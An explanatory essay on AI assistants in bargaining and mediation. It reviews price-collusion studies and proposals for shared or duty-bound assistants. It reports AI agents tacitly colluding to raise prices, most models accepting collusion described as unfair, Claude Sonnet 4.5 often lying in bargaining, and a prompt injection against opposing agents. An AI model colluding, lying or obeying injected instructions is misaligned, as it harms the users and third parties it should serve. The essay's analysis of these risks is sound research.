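A personal assistant can't protect its user from the other side's assistant if the two coordinate at the user's expense. Such coordination would be hard to detect in a conversation. If a bicycle sells for 60 dollars, you can't tell from the price alone whether the assistants bargained hard, compromised early or went easy on each other. The best evidence on tacit collusion therefore comes from firms that repeatedly set prices for similar goods, because economists can estimate what those prices would be under competition and compare them with what customers pay.

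### Petrol stations in Germany

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. There was no published list of the stations that bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The researchers measured how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them around the summer of 2017.

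Well-run stations might both buy software and earn more, so simply comparing stations with and without it could mislead. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted, since a brand's policy depends less on one station's circumstances. This serves the same purpose as the random draw in Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment, but less reliably, because a brand that introduces software may change other things at the same time.

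By this method, adoption raised margins (the difference between a station's selling price and its costs) by about 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), put the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both adopted, and found no change where only one did. In the ideal test of two-sided assistance, the whole effect would be an interaction between the competitors' adoption. If a station's margin was 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

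Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, which suggests that the software did not raise margins elsewhere just by predicting demand better. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. In theory, fast retaliation sustains collusion by making undercutting less profitable.

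However, high prices don't prove collusion. According to *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a single firm with a superior algorithm can push prices above the competitive level without coordination. That explanation is less likely here because a single adopter made no difference. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand, and they couldn't observe whether competing stations used the same software.

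### Language models that set prices

Laboratory markets remove much of this uncertainty because researchers choose the costs and the demand. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two firms sell similar products for 300 periods, with a separate AI agent setting each firm's price. After each period, each agent saw both prices but only its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for its next decision. The agents could not send each other messages. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation, retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was also an AI.

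The table shows the benchmarks that follow from the study's demand formula if each item costs a firm $1 to supply.

| Situation | Firm's price | Items it sells per period | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | $1.47 | 47 | $22.30 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | 36 | $33.70 |
| One firm undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | $1.66 | 62 | $41.20 |

Both firms earn about 50% more at the monopoly price, but each could earn more still for one period by undercutting the other. Under the repeated-game condition, they can sustain the monopoly price if they value the next period's profit at least 40% as much as the current period's.

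The main experiment ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both versions but were much higher with the first, passing the monopoly price in some runs. Total profits with the first version were close to the monopoly level. When asked directly, agents with that version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on rather than the information they had. A shop owner could write either version without thinking of collusion.

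Fish and colleagues then searched the agents' written plans for a reason for the high prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences contained the words "price war" or "pricing war", but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set prices again. It set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Avoiding retaliation therefore explains part of the high prices, but the plans mentioned price wars so rarely that there are probably other causes.

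GPT-4 is an old model, but the study's August 2026 revision reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms use different kinds of agents. Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where each could sell several products. Researchers are still working out how robust such behaviour is. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studies agents in more simulated markets and cites work on how fragile collusion between them is, while *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) looks at ways to reduce collusion.

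Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) openly proposed collusion to models in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, whereas nobody proposed it to the agents in these markets. In two four-player games, they offered a model an arrangement that would give it and one partner an advantage, and told it that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of these offers. The other two refused every such offer, but often accepted when the description didn't say the arrangement was unfair.

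An arrangement took effect only if the chosen partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of one kind, but only 3% of these arrangements went ahead because it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused. A single station without software had a similar effect in the German petrol markets. The models may have treated the offers as part of a game in which no person could lose anything, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to what they would do with a user's money.

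### Landlords with a common adviser

Most German stations with the software let it set prices on its own, according to its developers. American landlords who used software from the company RealPage were more like people with an adviser, because the software recommended rents and the landlords decided. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, describes how this allegedly worked. Competing landlords gave RealPage private data every day, including how many tenants had renewed their leases and at what rent. RealPage used the data to train and run a common pricing model, which recommended rents to the same landlords. Willow Bridge reviewed the recommendations daily.

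The department alleges that this aligned the landlords' prices and that the landlords understood it would. If so, having a human make the final decision isn't much of a safeguard against collusion. Each landlord can judge whether a recommended rent is good for business, but a rent that harms tenants may be very profitable. In the chip game, by contrast, people changed offers that looked unfair or risky to themselves.

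Most of the litigation has ended in settlements. The Justice Department filed its agreement with RealPage in November 2025, along with a *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). A federal judge had approved the agreement by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV reports that RealPage may no longer use confidential data to help landlords set rents. The department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge in July.

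Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved settlements in that case, according to a 15 October filing. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who was right.

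Some states still want to pursue RealPage despite the federal settlement, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Washington, D.C. also has a lawsuit, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027. The RealPage case is a useful example of how a common adviser could coordinate people, but the settlements don't establish that RealPage did so.

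### Who would lose in a conversation

None of these studies shows assistants colluding in a conversation between two people. In all of them, the people harmed would be people other than the software's users, such as drivers, tenants or the other players in a game.

The nearest equivalent in the bicycle sale has two buyers, one willing to pay up to 80 dollars and the other up to 75. If they compete, the price should rise to about 75. If their assistants both hold back and the bicycle sells for 50, the seller gets 25 dollars less. This is plausible because Fish and colleagues found similar results when AI agents bid against each other in auctions. They also note that Xianyu, the Chinese second-hand marketplace, has adopted a generative AI pricing tool, so the technology is already in use where individuals trade. But the two buyers in this example talk only to the seller, not to each other.

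When the people in a conversation collude, the victim is someone outside it. For example, a purchasing manager and a supplier might renew a contract every year because both assistants recommend keeping the old terms. The two avoid an awkward negotiation and might be satisfied with their assistants, but the manager's employer may overpay, and a cheaper rival never gets to bid.

If two people are spending their own money and nobody else is involved, collusion between their assistants could only harm the two users, by wasting some of what they could gain together or diverting it to fees. The pricing studies provide no evidence of this kind of harm, since their agents served the firms they worked for.

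### What could replace repetition

Two strangers negotiating a one-time bicycle sale have no future dealings to protect, so their assistants would need some other reason to bargain less hard against each other.

A shared provider is the most obvious candidate. Suppose one company supplies both assistants and receives 5% of the sale price. The seller can take $60 now or hold out for $70, with an 80% chance of getting it and a 20% chance of losing the sale. Before the fee, holding out gains her $24 on average instead of $20. The company prefers the quick sale, which pays it $3.00 instead of an average of $2.80. If the buyer could hold out for $50 with the same chance of success, he too would gain by waiting, but the company would again prefer the quick sale.

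Yet if both held out, the sale would fail and they would lose a joint gain of 40 dollars. An assistant that hurries its user can therefore serve that user badly and still be good for the pair. The harm is clearer if the company steers both people towards its own paid services, or if it uses one person's confidential limit to help the other. The proposed judgment against Willow Bridge bars pricing software that uses rivals' private data or pools data from different owners, either in training or in daily operation. A company with users on both sides of a sale could protect their confidential limits by separating their data in the same way.

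Shared training could produce similar behaviour without any common interest. If two copies of a model both tend to suggest the midpoint between the last two offers, they will settle quickly, whoever their users are. But the results for o3 in the Yale simulations show that using the same model doesn't reliably make agents gentle with each other. Fish and colleagues found high prices even between different kinds of agents, so collusion doesn't require identical models. Their agents' queries were not used to train the underlying models, and they leave open whether training on such data could link agents that never deal with each other directly.

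The third possibility is that a popular assistant constantly meets copies of itself, though it would need some record of those meetings to reward or punish the copies. The pricing agents had a single competitor and a record of up to 100 periods, and German petrol stations can watch each other's published prices. Bicycle sales, by contrast, happen in private chats between changing pairs of people, so an assistant that bargains hard in one sale won't face retaliation in the next unless its provider pools the records.

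### Telling collusion from compromise

If the seller's assistant drops its price from $75 to $60 in one message, this could be collusion, a sensible attempt to save the sale, or just how the model bargains. Any price from $40 to $80 is compatible with honest bargaining, so researchers need a different benchmark from the one they use in pricing studies.

Joint gain is a better measure. In an experiment, researchers can assign both people's limits and the value of the lock and the child seat, so they know that the best deal is worth 55 dollars. They could then randomly pair assistants from the same company or from different companies. If same-company pairs gained 41 dollars on average and mixed pairs gained 50, researchers would have reason to suspect the shared provider. But the gap might also arise because two copies of a model both fail to ask about the same extras.

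A concession alone doesn't show why an agent made it. In the simulated car sales, agents gave up valuable terms for nothing, which can look like collusion, but the other side's user benefited. Dividing things up isn't proof of collusion either. When two sellers each leave a product to the other, their customers lose a choice, but a buyer and a seller who each give way on what matters less to them are negotiating well.

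Collusion, unlike habit, depends on how the assistant expects the other side to respond. Researchers could replay the same conversation, much as Fish and colleagues did when they replaced an agent's plans, and tell the seller's assistant that the two people will never deal again. If it then bargains harder, its earlier restraint depended on the prospect of future dealings. Such restraint might be entirely proper between neighbours, since the seller may want to stay on good terms with the buyer.

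A more telling test would keep every message the same and change only which company the buyer's assistant appears to come from. The seller has no reason of her own to be more generous to a buyer who uses the same brand of assistant as she does. If her assistant gives way more easily to its own brand, that needs a good explanation, such as a reason to trust that brand's claims. If it treats both brands alike, it may still bargain poorly, but not because it favours its own brand.

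The remedy depends on the cause. Once someone points out a harmful behavior, a company can train its assistants to stop it, and it will probably want to if users are losing money. It has much less reason to if the behavior also increases its fees.

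## Experiments with one assistant that serves both people

Two people who don't know whose interests the other's assistant serves could share one assistant that has the same duties to both. In the bicycle sale, the seller would tell it that the lock and child seat are worth $5 to her, and the buyer would tell it they are worth $20 to him. It could then suggest adding them for $12.50, which would leave each person $7.50 better off, without telling either what the other had said. With two assistants, one assistant would have to reveal something first or guess what the other person wants.

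A shared assistant also gives both people the same model, so neither loses money because the other could afford a better model. But what each person types stays private only if the assistant's designers separate the two conversations. Samantha and her partner, who passed one phone back and forth during arguments, could each read everything the other typed.

People are still tempted to bluff about price even when the assistant is perfectly discreet. The assistant plays the same role as the trusted coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof, so their limit on what bargaining can achieve applies here too. If the seller expects the assistant to pick a price halfway between her minimum and the buyer's maximum, she does better by claiming a minimum of 55 than by admitting that it is 40. One way to avoid this is to settle the price before bringing in the assistant.

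### Improving a finished deal

In 1985, Howard Raiffa, who studied negotiation, proposed a method he called post-settlement settlement. Two people first negotiate a deal as usual. A neutral third party then talks to each in private and proposes a new deal, which replaces the first only if both accept it.

Yang and Nyarko tested the idea with an AI as the third party. In January 2026, 344 people in the United States worked in pairs to role-play the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. They chatted by text and could make binding offers that included a price and other terms. Each person earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. The researchers told participants they weren't competing with each other for the bonus.

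In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had access to the agreement and the pair's chat but not to each role's confidential instructions, so it got information about private interests only if people chose to share it. A second AI agent then used both interviews to draft a replacement, and each person saw it next to the original before deciding.

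Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. Afterwards, everyone rated five statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Control group | With AI intermediary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | +0.74 |
| The agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | +0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | +0.64 |
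| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | +0.35 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 | +0.04 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The gain in satisfaction (95% interval 0.38 to 1.11) is moderate. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the AI would be more satisfied about 62% of the time.

The AI kept the original price in 73 of 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. All 75 proposals contained additional terms. For example, 70 covered payment or the closing date, and 65 covered who would handle the transfer and pay its fees. By contrast, only 8 of 83 control pairs and 12 of 75 pairs in the AI group had written any additional terms into their own agreements, and most of those just restated the price or who would own the domain.

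It is hard to tell how much these terms were worth. A clause about the transfer might prevent a dispute in a real sale, but nobody in the role-play had to transfer anything. People also didn't always want what the AI suggested. Public recognition, such as crediting or promoting the other person, came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people whose views could be classified wanted it.

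Yang and Nyarko take the acceptances as evidence that the AI routinely found deals that made at least one person better off and nobody worse off. That follows only if people judged the new terms correctly. Participants knew in advance that the AI was looking for "win-win" improvements and that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, so some may have accepted a longer contract because it seemed likely to pay more.

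The biggest weakness is that the control group had no second stage. As Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, people may have been more satisfied because someone had asked about their needs, or because they had received an offer described as good for both sides. A control group could have had the same interview and then kept its original deal.

Another useful control would be an AI that drafts a proposal from the public chat alone. An AI can notice that a contract lacks a payment date without being told anyone's secrets. If this simpler AI did just as well, the benefit would come from careful drafting, which two separate assistants could also provide. The experiment had no pairs with separate assistants, so it can't show which arrangement is better. The experiment also offered nothing to the pairs that never reached a deal, about 11 out of 172.

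### Why people can be more open after a deal

A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch illustrates why Yang and Nyarko wait until there is a deal. While they negotiate the price, she hides her deadline so that the seller won't hold out for more. Once they agree on a price, he can't use the deadline to raise it. If he was also hiding a wish for a quick sale, the AI can now write an early closing date into the contract.

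A sceptic could reply that the second stage is just another negotiation, with the first deal as the new fallback. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which a better fallback did not make people more open and may have made them less so. They also cite theoretical work showing that adding a mediator doesn't by itself give rational people a reason to disclose anything.

The bicycle sale suggests that both sides of this argument are partly right. After agreeing on 60 dollars, the seller can safely admit that she would have taken 40, because she can veto any lower price. But the lock and the child seat create 15 dollars of new gain, and people can still bluff about what these extras are worth to them. If the buyer claims that they are worth only 10 dollars to him, an AI that splits the difference will charge him 7.50 dollars for them instead of 12.50.

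An AI that keeps the price fixed avoids this second round of haggling but misses some good trades. If the price stays at 60, the seller loses 5 dollars by including the extras, so she should refuse unless she gets something else in return, such as the buyer collecting the bicycle that evening.

Earlier software for post-settlement settlement had much weaker results. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 study by Rangaswamy and Shell in which 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached this stage. Six reopened the deal and three improved it. Gettinger and colleagues (2016) ran a larger study on a negotiation website called Inspire. Of the 163 pairs with an inefficient deal, 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21 (13% of the 163) ended up with a better deal.

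The older systems calculated new deals from numerical preferences that people had entered before negotiating. People's preferences had often changed by the end, but Inspire didn't let them update the numbers. People also had to reopen talks with the other person, which some found unpleasant. Yang and Nyarko's AI asked people in ordinary language what they now wanted and wrote the new deal itself, so they only had to talk for three minutes and make a decision.

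Still, the 87% and 13% figures aren't directly comparable. The software studies counted deals that improved by a numerical measure, whereas Yang and Nyarko counted deals that people accepted. People could also skip the second stage in the older systems, and among the Inspire pairs that entered it, 40% improved their deal.

### From kinder wording to binding terms

Earlier AI intermediaries changed what people said without proposing a deal. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), as Yang and Nyarko summarise it, a language model rephrased one person's messages in a heated political conversation. The other person, who had no assistance, had a better experience, but neither person changed their views.

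Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, which collected the private opinions of people in a group that disagreed and drafted statements meant to express what they had in common. People preferred these statements to a human mediator's, and the groups moved towards agreement. Like Yang and Nyarko's intermediary, the system took input from each person separately, but nobody had to give anything up by endorsing a statement.

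AI has a larger role in newer studies. Huq and colleagues' conciliatory assistant had everyone's survey answers and wrote whole messages for all sides. It led people with different opinions to spend more time together. Yang and Nyarko say they know of no earlier published study in which a confidential language model proposed a binding replacement to two real parties. The German legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller described a similar "contract embellisher" in November 2026 but did not test it.

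### Agents that stand in for the absent person

Aoyama and colleagues give AI the most control, because in their Intersubjective Model each person talks only to an agent that plays the other person. If Alice says she went to the cinema, her agent, which plays Bob, extracts that fact and sends it to Bob's agent, which plays Alice. Bob's agent stores the fact and tells Bob when it fits the conversation, perhaps hours later and in different words.

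The agents can also change the message on purpose. For a lively chat, they would drop signs of how strongly someone feels and express everything with enthusiasm. For a teenager and someone in their eighties, they would replace expressions the other generation might not understand. The researchers call these changes "modulation" because they are deliberate, not errors.

Aoyama and colleagues built a Japanese prototype with GPT-4o for people meeting for the first time. They used a small pilot to adjust its timing and wording but did not run a user study, so nobody knows whether it helps people get along. They leave controlled experiments, field trials and research on long-term effects to future work.

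In a quarrel, this design could mislead people because each agent answers immediately, before the real person has heard anything. If Leila tells her agent that the missed birthday dinner hurt her, it might reply with sympathy in Sam's name, and she might think he has apologised. The prototype had instructions to be evasive when it lacked the information to answer a question, but expressing sympathy doesn't require any information. In the pilot, GPT-4o tended to produce generic empathy, so the researchers told it not to begin messages that way.

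### Fees, secrets and missing anger

A company that runs a shared assistant may put its own interests ahead of both users'. Yang and Nyarko call their AI an information fiduciary, meaning that it receives confidential information and must not use it against the person who shared it. They cite Khan and Pozen (2019), who object that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once, and that the label may mainly help companies avoid stricter regulation. Tuch (2021) replies that the law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a company's duties with its managers' duties.

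Yang and Nyarko add that the objection matters less for an AI that serves two people in a single sale and makes no money from what they tell it. Their experiment met these conditions, but a marketplace might not. The right to refuse a proposal gives only partial protection. Suppose the marketplace offers the lock and the child seat for 12.50 dollars but attaches a 6-dollar escrow service, with each person paying half. Both still gain 4.50 dollars, so both should accept, although each would have gained 7.50 without the escrow. The marketplace could prevent this by letting them remove any paid service from the proposal and keep the rest.

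A proposal can also reveal a secret. If it includes a closing date three days away and the seller didn't ask for one, he can guess that the buyer is in a hurry. This does little harm in a one-time sale once the price is fixed, but it could lead to worse terms in the next contract for a purchasing manager who bargains with the same supplier every month.

The experiment's design offers some protection against deliberate snooping, because each person talks to an interviewer that hasn't seen the other person's interview and so can't be tricked into repeating it. But someone could hide instructions in their own answers for the agent that reads both interviews, much as one entrant in the MIT competition used prompt injection on opposing agents. Yang and Nyarko didn't test for this or measure how much people could infer from the proposals.

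A third concern is that the AI changes what people mean. Aoyama and colleagues answer that messages already lose meaning when people lack a shared language or shared experience, and that an AI can restore some of it. This is a good defence of translation but a less convincing one of an agent that removes anger, since Sam may need to know how angry Leila is to understand that a quick apology won't be enough. Yang and Nyarko's design largely avoids the problem because people write to each other directly, and the AI's words take effect only after both have read and accepted them.

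A quarrel also has no moment like the fixing of the price in the domain sale, which made secrets safer to share because they could no longer do harm afterwards. If Leila tells a shared assistant that she is thinking of ending the friendship, the assistant can't easily act on this without Sam noticing.

### Separate assistants with duties to the other side

Another option is to let each person keep their own assistant but limit what it may do to the other person. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about this. According to two unnamed people, the company wants to know how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome reasonable. It has also considered how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined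 to comment to the newspaper.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave and already includes some duties of this kind. Claude acts on behalf of its principals but should still take third parties' interests into account. It should also be honest with everyone it deals with, including people it doesn't represent, and avoid even white lies, but it may keep information to itself. A delegate that followed these rules could withhold the bicycle seller's limit of 40 dollars but couldn't invent a rival bidder. It is less clear whether an adviser could draft that lie, since the seller herself would send it.

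Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always live up to the document. In PieArena, for example, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often lied when it bargained only over price.

An agent may do nearly as well for its user when it also considers the other side. Colliander reports that in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, half the agents were told to be ruthless and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from the company's cheapest model to the stronger Opus made about six times as much difference. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times report, some cooperative agents knowingly took books their users ranked lower so that everyone would get one. But these were books that colleagues wanted to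 give away, and people might accept less generosity from an agent negotiating their salary.

Honesty could put an agent at a greater disadvantage than generosity. In the meeting simulations by Smith and colleagues, lying raised an agent's average score by 0.29 on a similar scale. If only one company forbids its assistants to lie, users who want an advantage can switch to another company's, so rules requiring honesty may need to cover every provider. According to Colliander, the researchers behind the book trades point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

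Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. If the other side could read the document, it would help them check that the agent has permission to make a deal. It could also make hard bargaining more effective, because a signed price limit that the user can't quickly change would meet Schelling's condition for a credible commitment. If both agents had such a limit, a worthwhile sale could fail even though both had been honest.

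Giving each assistant duties to the other person therefore solves a different problem from sharing one assistant. These duties can reduce lies and threats, but each assistant still knows only its own user's private interests. People could combine the two approaches by having honest, separate assistants negotiate the price and then asking a neutral assistant to look for improvements. The separate assistants could also check the neutral assistant's proposal for unnecessary fees before their users accept it.
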